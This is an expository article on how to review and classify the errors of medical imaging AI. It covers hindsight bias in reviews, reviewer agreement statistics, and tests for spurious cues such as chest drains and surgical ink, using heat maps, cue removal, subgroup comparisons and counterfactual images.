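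English screening guidance judges an error by whether most screeners would have detected the cancer. According to *Interval cancers explained in the NHS Breast Screening Programme* (last updated in 2020), 80 of every 100 women whose interval cancers are reviewed had a normal mammogram, 13 had cancers that most screeners would not have detected, and 7 had cancers that most would have detected. The Norwegian study classed 24% as missed. These figures can't show whether the countries differ in screening quality, because the Norwegian test was "obvious findings" and the English test is "most screeners would have detected".

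According to the English guidance, screening units also vary in how they apply the classes. In England, if other screeners think the changes should have been picked up, the case is a notifiable safety incident and the woman should receive a formal apology. A hospital that reviews its software's errors may also have reasons to prefer one label over another, particularly if calling an error unjustified means a dispute with the maker.

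### How knowing the answer changes the label

Hindsight makes abnormalities look more obvious. *Errors in Radiology* (2024), a review of the literature on radiologists' mistakes, compares the effect to the children's book *Where's Wally?*, in which it is hard to see how anyone could overlook Wally once someone has pointed him out.

*Influence of review design on percentages of missed interval breast cancers* (2005) measured how the design of a review affects the percentage of cancers classed as missed. Six radiologists reviewed the earlier mammograms of 231 interval cancers from the Norwegian programme. They knew which women had developed cancer in the informed designs but not in the blinded designs, where the mammograms were mixed with other cases, including normal ones.

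| Review design | Cancers classed as missed |
|---|---|
| Blinded, individual | 46 (19.9%) |
| Blinded, in pairs | 54 (23.4%) |
| Informed, individual | 83 (35.9%) |
| Informed, by consensus | 78 (33.8%) |

The share of cancers that individual reviewers judged to have been missed rose by 16 percentage points, or a factor of 1.8, when they knew the answer. The threshold had an even larger effect. Thirty-nine cancers counted as missed when at least four radiologists had to have rated them "probably benign" or more suspicious, but only three did when the rating had to be at least "probably malignant".

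Only part of the increase is bias, because informed reviewers know there is something to find and can look for it, whereas blinded reviewers overlook things just as the original readers did. Informed review is therefore better for establishing whether a sign was present. But the label of justified or unjustified depends mainly on whether a competent reader would have acted on the sign, and blinded review is better for establishing that.

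Even blinded reviewers know they are taking part in a review, which may make them suspicious of everything. Gordon, Borugian and Warren-Burhenne (2006), in *A True Screening Environment for Review of Interval Breast Cancers*, describe a pilot that avoided this by mixing old films into radiologists' daily work at a busy screening centre. *The epidemiology, radiology and biological characteristics of interval breast cancers* reports that, in a pilot of this design, informed reviewers called some interval cancers positive more often than unaware reviewers did.

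A more recent Norwegian study appears to contradict this. Moshina, Gräwingholt and colleagues (2024), in *Digital breast tomosynthesis in mammographic screening*, had five radiologists review 110 screening examinations of women who later had a cancer diagnosis. The radiologists classed 41 (37.3%) as false negatives in the blinded review but only 18 (16.4%) in the informed review.

The reversal comes from the different rules the two reviews used. In the blinded review, an examination counted as a false negative if at least two radiologists scored it 2 ("probably benign") or higher on a five-point scale. The informed panel required obvious findings at the site of the cancer. It also discussed only the 57 examinations that at least one blinded reader had scored 2 or higher, and classed the other 53 as true negatives without looking at them again. The panel could therefore overturn a false-negative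 label from the blinded review, but it could not give one to an examination that every blinded reader had scored below 2.

The blinded rule was also very lenient, and would have flagged 43 of 90 examinations of women whose next screening was normal. A mark anywhere in the breast counted for these women, so this figure isn't directly comparable with the one for cancers. If the rule is tightened to require a 3 or higher from at least three radiologists, the blinded count falls to 15, below the informed count. To compare two products by their share of unjustified errors, a hospital would need to use the same review design and threshold for both.

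### Causes recorded for software errors

Reviewers of AI errors have mostly recorded causes. For each error, Maiter and colleagues in Sheffield compared the nodule software's output with the film, the radiologist's report and the cancer team's diagnosis, so this was an informed review. The clinicians who treated the patients had never seen the output. *Multicenter, Multinational, and Multivendor Validation of an Artificial Intelligence Application* gives a similar breakdown for the neck fracture software.

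| Software | False positives | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Lung nodules, chest X-ray | 943 films: normal or variant anatomy (69.9%), disease other than cancer (31.2%), technical factors (4.8%) | 34 films, 22 with a visible abnormality: masses over 30 mm (14), collapsed lung (4), nodules (3), fluid around the lung (2), persistent consolidation (2) |
| Neck fractures, CT | 14 scans: degenerative changes (6), older fractures (3), image artefacts (3) | 15 scans: fracture not displaced (9) or displaced by less than 3 mm (6); severe artefacts over the fracture in 3 |

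Some of the errors on the chest films had more than one cause. The nodule software's published sensitivity also implies 36 misses instead of 34, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

*Educational insights of artificial intelligence assisted chest radiograph interpretation* lists more causes of false positives but does not count them. Besides the nipple, shoulder blade and end-on vessels, the consultant who re-reviewed the errors found breast shadows, a "companion shadow" (a normal line of soft tissue alongside a bone) and an underexposed film on which the software reported fluid, consolidation and partial collapse. Wires and other common metal objects did not cause false positives with this product, although the Sheffield software marked a pacemaker.

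### From a cause to a verdict

A cause such as "nipple shadow" identifies what the software marked, but not whether a competent reader would have made the same mistake. The nodule, neck fracture and pictorial studies report only causes, so the verdicts below are inferences from the definitions of justified and unjustified errors. They assume that the recorded causes are correct.

| Recorded cause | Likely verdict | Reason |
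|---|---|---|
| Pacemaker or breast implant called a nodule | Unjustified | A competent reader recognises the object |
| End of the first rib called a nodule | Unjustified | Radiologists readily dismiss it, according to Maiter and colleagues |
| Nipple or end-on vessel called a nodule | Could be either | It can look like a small nodule, but markers on the nipples or an earlier film may settle the matter |
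| Old rib fracture or other benign disease called cancer | Often justified | There is a real abnormality, and the mistake is about its meaning |
| Underexposed film called fluid | Could be either | The film is misleading, but a careful reader would notice the poor exposure |
| Older neck fracture called acute | Often justified | The fracture is real, and only its age is wrong |
| Neck fracture missed under severe artefacts | Justified | The artefacts obscure the evidence |
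| Lung mass over 30 mm missed | Unjustified, unless something hid it | A visible mass of that size is hard to excuse |

The last row covers 14 of the 22 visible misses in Sheffield. The likely explanation is that the maker had trained the software to find nodules, which are smaller than 30 mm by definition. But that is a limit on what the software was built to do, not a reason found in the image. The same is true of the fracture software that did not flag a film of Paget's disease. Recording "outside the software's intended use" as a separate cause would help, because the remedy is to tell clinicians about the limit.

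The original reports provide a rough check on the false positives, and they show that the Sheffield radiologists had called few of those films abnormal. But at least 58.5% of all the reports in the study drew on earlier images, which the software did not have. The reviewer in the pictorial study also worked without restrictions. The software's errors will look less excusable the more information reviewers have that it lacked.

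In the neck fracture study, two radiologists read every scan without clinical information. They disagreed on 7 of the 15 scans with a missed fracture but only 3 of the 14 with a false positive. By that measure, the missed fractures were more excusable than the false positives, although the listed causes make both seem reasonable.

*Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?* comes closer to judging whether errors were justified. Two radiologists classed each interval cancer as a true negative, minimal signs or a false negative, and checked whether an AI system had marked the right place. If these results were combined, the AI's failure to mark a cancer with minimal signs would be roughly justified, while failure to mark one classed as a false negative would not. The classes describe how visible the cancer was to people, so they don't show what the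 AI responded to.

Lists of human errors also don't separate justified errors from unjustified ones. *Errors in Radiology* describes a classification with twelve types, which two radiologists applied to 1,269 errors. The most common type, at 42%, was underreading, in which the radiologist missed a visible finding. That includes missing a faint shadow behind a rib as well as missing a large mass in plain view. The review also gives a much stricter definition, under which a mistake counts as an error only if the radiologist had everything needed for the right diagnosis and there was no room for disagreement. Most justified errors would not meet that definition.

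### When a mimic supplies a false excuse

Suppose a classifier reports a pneumothorax on the X-ray of a patient who has a chest drain and a skin fold but no pneumothorax. The reviewer notices that the fold looks like the edge of a collapsed lung and labels the error justified. If the classifier was responding to the drain, the reviewer has excused an error caused by a spurious cue.

The way software displays its findings makes this mistake more likely. The Sheffield software circled the location of each suspected nodule without outlining the nodule itself. A chest X-ray flattens the ribs, vessels, skin and lungs into one picture, so a circle almost anywhere will contain some normal structure, and a reviewer asked to name the cause will usually find one. Researchers could check how much this matters by adding circles in random places and seeing how often reviewers name a plausible cause for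 those too.

The published breakdown of neck fractures covers only the 15 that the software missed, so it can't show whether the software missed them because they were subtle. All 15 were small and barely displaced, if at all, but subtlety would explain little if most of the fractures in the 140 scans that the software got right were equally subtle.

Reviewers can also make the opposite mistake and condemn every error that involves a device. Wang and colleagues audited medical exam questions that come with images, and they point out that a chest tube may be the subject of a question. They count a device as a shortcut only when it lets the model bypass the finding the question is meant to test. Their audit confirmed 9 such cases and left 48 as borderline.

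These influences probably have opposite effects. Knowing the truth makes a missed finding look obvious, so reviewers are more likely to label the error "unjustified", whereas seeing the software's mark next to a plausible mimic may make them more likely to label it "justified". The interval cancer studies measure only the effect of knowing the truth, so it is uncertain which influence is stronger in a review of software errors.

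### One review from start to finish

These problems suggest a sensible order for a review. For example, the software might mark a nodule on the chest X-ray of a patient whose follow-up CT is clear.

The reviewer first reads the film with only the clinical information that the software's users would normally have, and writes down a diagnosis and the location of anything suspicious. The film should be mixed with others that the software read correctly. *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, for example, added 90 normal mammograms so that the radiologists would not assume there was always something to find.

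The organisers then reveal the software's output and its mark, but not the CT result. The order matters because people are influenced by an opinion they have already seen. *Errors in Radiology* warns that a radiologist who reads a colleague's earlier report is more likely to repeat its mistake, and recommends looking at the images first. After seeing the mark, the reviewer records whether a competent colleague could reasonably have marked that spot. Since the software is right about some of the films, the reviewer can't assume the mark is wrong.

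The reviewer then sees the true answer and the evidence for it. The reviewer can dispute that answer, for example if the CT was done so much later that a small infection could have cleared up. Otherwise, the reviewer chooses a final label. Four options seem to be enough: justified, unjustified, impossible to judge from the image, and probably not an error. The reviewer records the cause and severity in separate fields, as in RADPEER, so that a harmless but absurd mistake doesn't get a mild label.

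If the final label differs from the judgement before the CT result, both should stay on record. The difference directly measures how much hindsight affected the reviewer. The AI mammography study used a simpler version of this sequence, in which the two radiologists looked at the screening images before the images from diagnosis. However, they knew that every woman had developed cancer, so the sequence hid only the cancer's location. They could also see the original readers' comments and marks.

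A second reviewer does the same work independently before the two compare labels. The two radiologists in the mammography study, who had 7 and 47 years of experience, decided by consensus. A consensus label is useful, but it doesn't show whether both reviewers agreed from the start or one persuaded the other. When reviewers disagreed in the neck fracture study, a third radiologist read the scan and the majority decided. In the study with 90 normal mammograms, a case went to a conference if any of three radiologists found it suspicious.

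Some cases will remain unsettled. The neck fracture researchers dropped five scans on which three radiologists could not agree and three more that they classed as indeterminate. Dropping such cases is reasonable when establishing a reference standard, but in a review of errors it would remove many of the errors most likely to be justified.

### How far reviewers agree

Suppose two reviewers label 100 errors:

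| | Second reviewer: justified | Second reviewer: unjustified |
|---|---|---|
| **First reviewer: justified** | 60 | 15 |
| **First reviewer: unjustified** | 10 | 15 |

The two reviewers agree on 75 of the 100 cases. But the first labels 75% of cases "justified" and the second 70%, so they would often agree even if they labelled at random in those proportions. They would both choose "justified" in 0.75 × 0.70 = 52.5% of cases and "unjustified" in 0.25 × 0.30 = 7.5%, for a total of 60%. Kappa, which discounts this chance agreement, is (0.75 − 0.60)/(1 − 0.60) = 0.375.

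Kappa depends on the mix of labels as well as on how often reviewers agree. If the two reviewers had agreed on "justified" 75 times and never on "unjustified", with the same 25 disagreements, raw agreement would still be 75%, but chance agreement would be 78% and kappa about −0.14. A negative value makes sense here because the reviewers would never have agreed that an error was unjustified.

The rule for settling disagreements can change the number of unjustified errors more than the choice of reviewer does. In the example, the number is 15 if both reviewers must label an error unjustified, and 40 if one reviewer's label is enough. The first reviewer alone would report 25 and the second 30.

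Agreement on grades of human error is worse than in this example. In *Interrater agreement in the evaluation of discrepant imaging findings* (2012), 21 specialist radiologists scored 25 cases from a hospital's quality assurance database, using an older version of RADPEER with scores from 1 to 4. They saw the anonymized images, the reason for each examination and a description of the discrepancy. Kappa was 0.11 for the full scale and 0.20 when the researchers combined the scores into two grades (1 or 2, and 3 or 4).

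That two-grade split is close to the distinction between justified and unjustified errors, except that it groups "no error" with "understandable miss". If reviewers used both grades equally often, a kappa of 0.20 would mean that two of them agreed 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Some of the disagreement was about whether there was any discrepancy at all, on which the radiologists differed in 20 of the 25 cases. Reviewers who start from errors confirmed by biopsy or follow-up might therefore agree more.

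Researchers also categorize errors by multimodal models, which take images and text and reply in words. In *Beyond Classification Accuracy*, Jing, Jia and colleagues (2025) had neurologists classify 100 wrong answers to difficult neurology cases. The neurologists attributed 51% to reasoning errors, meaning the model identified the key findings but drew the wrong conclusion, and 27% to perception errors. The other categories were gaps in knowledge, grounding errors and visual hallucinations.

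None of these categories records whether the mistake was excusable. A reasoning error, for example, could be one that most neurologists would make or one that none would. Many of the errors might have been excusable, because senior physicians correctly answered only 40% of the direct diagnosis questions and 35.5% of the complex ones.

Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025), in *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*, divide errors into those of perception, interpretation and communication, with subtypes such as seeing something that isn't there or contradicting one's own findings. They tested 2025 models, since replaced by newer ones, on 50 cases. On one kidney X-ray, GPT-5 overlooked a balloon-like swelling at the lower end of the ureter, the tube from the kidney to the bladder, and reported cysts in kidneys that were normal. Radiologists could see the swelling clearly, so this error looks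 unjustified. Board-certified radiologists scored 83% on the same cases, which suggests many of the models' other errors were unjustified too.

Both papers report high agreement, but about other things:

| Study | What agreed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Interrater agreement in the evaluation of discrepant imaging findings* | 21 radiologists' grades for the same human errors | Kappa 0.11, or 0.20 with two grades |
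| *Multicenter, Multinational, and Multivendor Validation of an Artificial Intelligence Application* | Two radiologists on whether a neck fracture was present | Kappa 0.85 |
| Datta and colleagues | Scores for GPT-5's answers in repeated runs on the same cases | Mean kappa 0.64 |
| Jing and colleagues | An automated grader's scores and neurologists' consensus scores | Correlation above 0.9 |

Only the top row concerns agreement on how bad an error was. The other rows show that radiologists can agree well about a fracture, that a model can be fairly consistent, and that software can imitate a panel's scoring, but two neurologists might still put the same error in different categories.

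If agreement on software errors is as low as it was for RADPEER, two reviewers are too few. A larger panel gives a more stable result, which can be reported as the share of members who call an error unjustified. The Spearman–Brown formula estimates the panel's reliability, meaning how well that share would correlate with the share from another panel of the same size. If kappa is treated as the correlation r between two reviewers, the reliability of a panel of k reviewers is kr/(1 + (k − 1)r). With r = 0.20, three reviewers reach only 0.43, and it takes 16 to reach 0.80. With the example's kappa of 0.375, seven reviewers are enough to reach 0.80.

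Few hospitals could spare 16 radiologists for this, so most would do better to clarify the question before enlarging the panel. Reviewers could agree on the standard of competence, work through practice cases together and confirm that each case is an error before grading it. Hospitals can measure whether this raises agreement on software errors by comparing the independent labels that each review already produces.

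## Testing whether a spurious cue caused the error

A reviewer who sees a skin fold next to the software's mark has found one possible reason for a false pneumothorax call, but the film may contain several. *Impact of AI Assistance in Pneumothorax Detection on Chest Radiographs* (2025) lists rib edges, the border of the heart, air pockets in diseased lung, gas in the stomach, chest tubes and skin folds as common causes. An intensive care film could easily show four of these. To find out which of them the model responded to, reviewers need to know how its output changes when a given cue changes, or how its error rate differs between images with and without that cue.

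### Heat maps

The simplest heat maps, or saliency maps, use gradients. For each pixel i, the map shows the size of ∂S/∂xᵢ, the rate at which the score S changes as the pixel's brightness xᵢ changes. Reviewers tend to take a bright patch on the lesion as a sign that the model used the lesion, and a bright patch elsewhere as a sign that it used a spurious cue.

A saliency map shows where in the image a model responded but not which property it responded to, so a bright patch on the lesion does not rule out a spurious cue. A map centred on a mole could come from a model that responds to irregular pigment, or from one that responds to the pinkish tint of the whole photograph, since the tint changes the mole's pixels too. In *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, a 2023 preprint on skin cancer classifiers, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues argue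 that saliency maps work best for features with a definite location and would probably miss most of the features they found by other means.

A gradient's size also doesn't show its direction. In the mammogram that scored 0.087, the map overlapped the cancer, but it would also have done so if the model had treated the lesion as evidence against cancer.

Changing a feature slightly and removing it completely can also give different results. Suppose a model's score is the larger of two signals, 0.9 from the edge of a collapsed lung and 0.8 from a chest drain. A tiny change to the lung edge changes the score and a tiny change to the drain doesn't, so the map shows only the lung edge, which would reassure a radiologist. But the drain alone would have produced a score of 0.8, and the model would call a pneumothorax on any film with a drain, even if the lung had fully re-expanded.

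### A trial of heat maps from biased models

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested whether heat maps help clinicians notice that a model is using the wrong information. They recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. Each clinician read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including the chest X-ray, and judged how likely each of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was to be a cause. Without AI, the clinicians were 73.0% accurate. Each then saw three cases with predictions from a reasonably accurate model and three with predictions from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. A random half of the clinicians also saw heat maps.

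| Change in accuracy, in percentage points (95% confidence interval) | Prediction only | Prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Sound model | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, one biased model gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over, and its maps displayed the fault by highlighting irrelevant signs such as low bone density. Clinicians who saw those maps did 2.3 points better than those who didn't, but the confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2, so the maps may have helped a little or not at all.

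These clinicians were diagnosing patients rather than auditing software, and each saw only three biased predictions. A panel that looked through fifty maps from one model might well notice that they repeatedly highlighted the bones. So the trial is better evidence against relying on a map to explain a single error than against looking for patterns across many maps.

Later work adds a difficulty with newer networks. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches, describes each patch with a list of numbers, and gathers information from all of them into one summary list that determines the diagnosis. Bai, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Classification*, built maps by comparing the summary with each patch. If cₖ is the cosine similarity between the summary and patch k, which is highest when the two lists point in the same direction, the patch's relevance is

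rₖ = exp(cₖ) / Σⱼ exp(cⱼ)

and the values for all the patches add up to 1. On a public collection of breast ultrasound images, a standard vision transformer could diagnose reliably while the most relevant patches lay outside the lesion. ResNet-50, an older type of network, tended to have its top-scoring region on the lesion.

Bai and colleagues take this as a sign that the transformer's diagnosis was poorly grounded in the lesion. That may be right, but similarity doesn't show that a patch influenced the diagnosis. By the last layer, each patch's description also contains information from other patches, so a patch of ordinary tissue can carry information about a tumour some distance away. A bright patch outside the lesion is therefore a reason to test for a spurious cue, but it doesn't prove there is one.

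### Removing the cue

The direct test is to change the cue and leave everything else alone. The effect of a cue on one image is

effect = score with the cue − score without the cue

and an error is cue-driven if removing the cue corrects the call. Take three harmless moles that a surgeon has circled in ink, and a classifier that calls melanoma at a score of 0.50 or above:

| | Score with ink | Score without ink | Effect | Call without ink | Cue-driven? |
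|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mole A | 0.72 | 0.31 | 0.41 | Benign | Yes |
| Mole B | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.35 | Melanoma | No |
| Mole C | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.04 | Benign | Yes |

The ink had a large effect on the score for mole B, but the classifier would have been wrong without it. The effect on mole C's score was tiny, and it changed the call only because the score was so close to the threshold. A slightly different camera angle might have done the same. Reviewers can check this by photographing the mole several times without changing anything, to see how much the score varies. The verdicts also depend on the threshold. At 0.60, the error on mole B becomes cue-driven and the call on mole C is no longer an error, so it makes sense to record the size of the effect as well as the verdict.

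Removing a cue from the image can test false positives, and misses in which the cue lowered the score. It can't test a miss caused by a cue's absence, like the faint pneumothorax in a patient who had no drain yet, because that film has no cue to remove. Researchers could insert a drain and watch the score rise from 0.2 to 0.8, but it might rise just as much on a healthy person's film. The insertion would show that the model responds to drains, but not whether it could have found this pneumothorax if it had learned to detect the disease.

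### Ink around moles

Dermatologists often mark a suspicious mole with gentian violet, a purple surgical ink, before cutting it out. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) tested how the ink affected a melanoma classifier already approved as a medical device in Europe. In 2018 the researchers photographed the same 130 lesions with and without ink, then cropped the marked photographs to leave only the lesion. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

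| | Without ink | With ink | Ink cropped out |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positives among 107 harmless moles | 17 | 58 | 3 |
| Specificity (share of harmless moles called harmless) | 84.1% | 45.8% | 97.2% |
| Melanomas detected, of 23 | 22 | 23 | 23 |
| AUC | 0.969 | 0.922 | 0.993 |

Of the 58 moles that were false positives with ink, at most 17 were also false positives without it, so the ink caused at least 41 of the errors (71%). The ink also caused the classifier to correctly label the one melanoma it had otherwise missed.

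Using the cropped photographs as the "without" condition would give a higher figure, at least 55 of 58. But cropping also left fewer false positives than the unmarked photographs had, so it evidently did more than remove the ink. It also removed the surrounding skin, and perhaps hair or shadows. The pair of real photographs is the better comparison because little except the ink changed between them.

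Gradient heat maps in the same study also linked the blue markings to the false positives, agreeing with the experiment. The researchers suggest that marked melanomas were common in the training images, and they advise against marking a lesion before photographing it for such software. The study is eight years old and its results may not apply to classifiers on sale today, but it still shows unusually clearly that a spurious cue caused particular errors in a marketed product.

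### Editing an X-ray

To test whether a chest drain caused a classifier's error, researchers have to edit the drain out of the film, since they can't remove it from the patient just for a test. The edit can leave traces that affect the model's output. For example, painting out the drain leaves a smooth strip across the lung that no real film contains, and the model's score may change because of the strip.

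A control edit helps separate the effect of removing the drain from the effect of painting over the film. Suppose the original film scores 0.80, the film with the drain painted out scores 0.35, and the film with a strip of the same shape painted over another part of the lung scores 0.60. Painting out the drain lowers the score by 0.80 − 0.35 = 0.45. Painting alone lowers it by 0.80 − 0.60 = 0.20, which leaves 0.25 for the drain. This assumes that the two effects simply add and that the control strip covered nothing important, such as part of the collapsed lung's edge.

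Removing one cue at a time can miss the cause of an error when a film contains several cues. Intensive care patients with a drain, for example, usually also have heart monitor wires on the chest. Suppose that either cue is enough by itself to give a score of 0.8. Removing only the drain leaves the score at 0.8, and so does removing only the wires. The researchers would wrongly conclude that neither cue caused the error, although it disappears when both are removed. To be thorough, they would have to test every combination. Four cues would require 15 edited versions of each film, and removing more cues means painting over more of the film.

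### Comparing films with and without a chest drain

Researchers can test for a spurious cue without editing images by sorting real films into those with the cue and those without, then comparing the model's performance on each group. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) reports the best-known case, a pneumothorax classifier with an AUC of 0.94 on films with drains and 0.77 on films without. The researchers had not set out to test for drains. A radiologist reviewing the false positives and false negatives of a publicly available model noticed that many of the missed cases had no drain, then labelled the pneumothorax films in the test set for drains and found that 80% had one.

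When the model called a pneumothorax, it was right 90% of the time in the drain group and 60% of the time in the group without drains. This comparison is less informative than the AUCs because pneumothorax is much more common among patients with drains, so even a model that ignored drains would make correct positive calls more often in that group.

*Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) found a similar gap for another classifier, with an AUC of 0.85 on films with drains and 0.77 on films without. A model that ignored drains could also show such a gap, because doctors put drains into patients with larger collapses, which are easier to see.

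A stronger version of the test uses cases in which only the cue or only the disease is present. Rudolph, Schachtner and colleagues (2022), in *Clinically focused multi-cohort benchmarking as a tool for external validation*, ran a public version of CheXNet, a chest X-ray model, on 6,258 films of patients lying on their backs. Of the 1,476 films with a pneumothorax, 73% showed a chest tube, compared with 13% of the 4,782 films without one. They then compared patients who had a pneumothorax but no tube with patients who had a tube but no pneumothorax.

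| Width of the air gap | AUC, pneumothorax without tube against tube without pneumothorax |
|---|---|
| Under 1 cm | 0.593 |
| 1 to 2 cm | 0.483 |
| Over 2 cm | 0.550 |

When the tubes and the disease went together, CheXNet's AUC was 0.875. In the crossed comparison, between sick patients without tubes and healthy patients with them, it was near 0.5. A model that responded only to the disease would do about equally well in both comparisons, while one that responded only to tubes would score far below 0.5 in the crossed comparison because it would rank the healthy patients above the sick ones. CheXNet's results suggest that it responded to both and that the two effects roughly cancelled out in the crossed comparison. The size of the pneumothorax doesn't explain this, since tubes were about equally common in all three size groups (72% to 76%) and the model did no better on the largest pneumothoraces.

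Rudolph and colleagues also tested CheXNet on 563 films from an emergency department, none of which showed tubes. Its AUC for pneumothorax was 0.719, while trainee radiologists reading as a group reached 0.964 and trainees from other specialties 0.837.

Better training can narrow the gap. *Pneumothorax and chest tube classification on chest x-rays* (Graf, Sitek and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that first outlines the lungs and then examines the patches most likely to contain a pneumothorax. The paper reports comparable performance with and without tubes. *Threshold optimization in AI chest radiography analysis* (2025) describes a later algorithm whose developers added hand-annotated films of patients lying down, which helped reduce false pneumothorax calls on drains. A hospital's own product may not have the fault of a model from the 2010s, but the comparison is easy enough to repeat.

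A difference in accuracy between two groups can also arise because a spurious cue is more common in one of them. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) examined a known difference between men and women in how well models detect pneumothorax. The difference was significant on a test set with the natural distribution of chest drains (p < 0.001), but not after the researchers made drains equally common in both sexes (p > 0.1). A hospital that compared only men and women would have found a real difference and might have looked for an anatomical cause.

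### What a subgroup gap says about one error

A subgroup comparison shows a tendency across many films, but reviewers have to label individual errors. Suppose a model misses 10% of pneumothoraces on films with a drain and 30% on films without one, and the films are otherwise alike. In 100 pneumothorax films without a drain, the model misses 30. It would probably have missed about 10 of those even with a drain, and the other 20 are due to the drain's absence. Each miss therefore has about a two-in-three chance of being due to the missing drain, but the comparison doesn't show which ones are. It is still useful for these misses because the films have no drain to remove, so the removal test can't be used.

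The result also depends on whether the cue is labelled correctly, and software often does the labelling. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) used a drain classifier with an AUC of only 0.84 on a balanced test of 60 images, but discarded the uncertain predictions, which should have removed many of the mistakes. *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (2026) used a better detector, with 97.1% accuracy, but applied it to films from other sources without checking the labels by hand. The paper acknowledges that some of these labels may be wrong.

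Random mistakes in these labels make the gap look smaller. In the example, if 15% of the films in each group belonged in the other, the measured miss rates would be 13% (0.85 × 10 + 0.15 × 30) and 27% (0.85 × 30 + 0.15 × 10), and the measured gap would shrink from 20 points to 14. A small gap measured with poor labels is therefore weak evidence that the cue doesn't matter.

### Generating altered images

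All the tests so far, apart from heat maps, start with a cue that somebody has already named. DeGrave and colleagues instead had software alter images until the classifier's output changed, and then asked dermatologists what was different. These altered images are called counterfactuals.

They audited five classifiers. Two were smartphone apps already available to consumers, Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection. ModelDerm was a 2018 academic classifier; a later version has European approval, but the researchers couldn't obtain it. DeepDerm reproduces a famous academic classifier, and the fifth, SIIM-ISIC, imitates the winner of a 2020 competition. The task was to tell melanomas from harmless lesions that resemble them, and the audit had five steps:

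1. The researchers trained a generative model alongside each classifier. Its training rewarded images that looked realistic, stayed close to the original and changed the classifier's output. They modified an existing technique so that the generator would change only features that affected the output. With two image collections, one of dermatoscope images and one of ordinary photographs, this made ten generative models.
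2. For each original, the generator produced a version that the classifier called benign and a version that it called malignant.
3. The researchers discarded pairs that failed to land on opposite sides of the threshold, or that contained visible flaws.
4. Two dermatologists independently examined the remaining pairs in random order, without knowing which version was which. They chose the image that looked more like a melanoma and listed every difference they could see.
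5. The researchers tallied the differences over thousands of images.

The features ranged from standard diagnostic signs to accidents of lighting:

| Feature | Effect on the classifiers | Medical relevance |
|---|---|---|
| Darker lesion | Towards melanoma, except in ModelDerm on dermatoscope images | Dermatologists use it |
| More colours in the lesion | Usually towards melanoma | Dermatologists use it |
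| Blue-white veil over the lesion | Mattered most in SIIM-ISIC | A specific sign of melanoma |
| Brown spots on the surrounding skin | Direction varied | Possible sign of age or sun exposure, but not in the guidelines |
| Hair on the surrounding skin | Usually towards benign in dermatoscope images | May indicate where on the body the lesion is |
| Grooves in the surrounding skin | Towards benign in Scanoma and ModelDerm | May indicate body site, age or sun exposure |
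| Pinker image | Towards benign in DeepDerm, towards melanoma in Scanoma | Almost certainly an accident of lighting or camera |

The middle rows make it hard to sort errors into two groups. Brown spots are a sign of sun exposure, which raises the risk of melanoma, so they carry some real information, but dermatologists would not diagnose a mole by them. They count as a spurious cue only if the definition includes cues that are informative but not part of accepted practice.

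A generator might introduce unintended changes, so DeGrave and colleagues checked one finding separately. They shifted the colour of 20,260 dermatoscope images by a fixed calculation and reran the classifiers. Making the images pinker moved DeepDerm's output towards benign and Scanoma's towards melanoma, as expected from the counterfactuals. The largest average change was a fall of 0.17 in DeepDerm's output. They could not check most other features this way, because there is no reliable method for adding a feature such as an irregular pigment network without changing anything else.

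### Three errors explained by counterfactuals

DeGrave and colleagues also applied the method to individual mistakes. Scanoma called one harmless lesion malignant, and the counterfactuals showed that its dark colour and irregular pigment network had contributed. The dermatologists on the research team found the lesion worrying for the same reasons and would have taken a biopsy. The team calls such failures "reasonable". This is about as close as any published case comes to a fully justified error, because there is evidence about both the image and the model. However, the dermatologists already knew the lesion was harmless, so a blind reading would strengthen the evidence.

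In another case, ModelDerm called a melanoma benign. To get a malignant output, the generator made the lesion lighter and redder and the surrounding hair sparser. Colour is medically relevant, but ModelDerm used it backwards, treating lighter lesions as more likely to be malignant. A reviewer with a heat map would probably have seen a bright patch on the lesion and concluded that nothing was wrong. The error is best labelled unjustified, even though a medically relevant feature partly caused it.

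The remaining case was mixed. Scanoma classified a harmless lesion as malignant partly because the lesion was dark and partly because the surrounding skin had no prominent grooves. Under a removal test, the error would count as cue-driven if adding grooves alone corrected the classification. But the counterfactual changed both features together, so it doesn't show whether grooves alone would have been enough.

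The tallies of how often a feature differed between the paired images don't measure how much that feature moves the score, because they also depend on how common the feature is, how easily the generator can draw it, and whether dermatologists notice it. A change too subtle to see could affect the output strongly and never be listed. Agreeing with dermatologists also doesn't guarantee accuracy. Scanoma agreed with them most often about which image looked more malignant, but other classifiers were better at diagnosis.

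### Asking a language model to find the cues

Thousands of pairs are a lot of work for two dermatologists. A chest X-ray experiment in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* used a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, to name the cues instead. The researchers applied a sparse autoencoder to an existing X-ray network. This tool breaks a network's internal activity into many separate features, most of them inactive on any one image. It produced 12,288 features, and the researchers kept the 120 that best distinguished films with a pneumothorax from films without one.

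The language model described what each feature highlighted and scored it from 0 to 10, without access to any drain labels. It gave 24 features a score of 8 or more when prompted to judge whether they marked a tube, drain, catheter or line. With a more general prompt, about whether a feature marked a spurious cue instead of evidence of a pneumothorax, it gave 38 features a score of 8 or more. The general prompt also let it identify cues other than drains, such as heart monitor leads.

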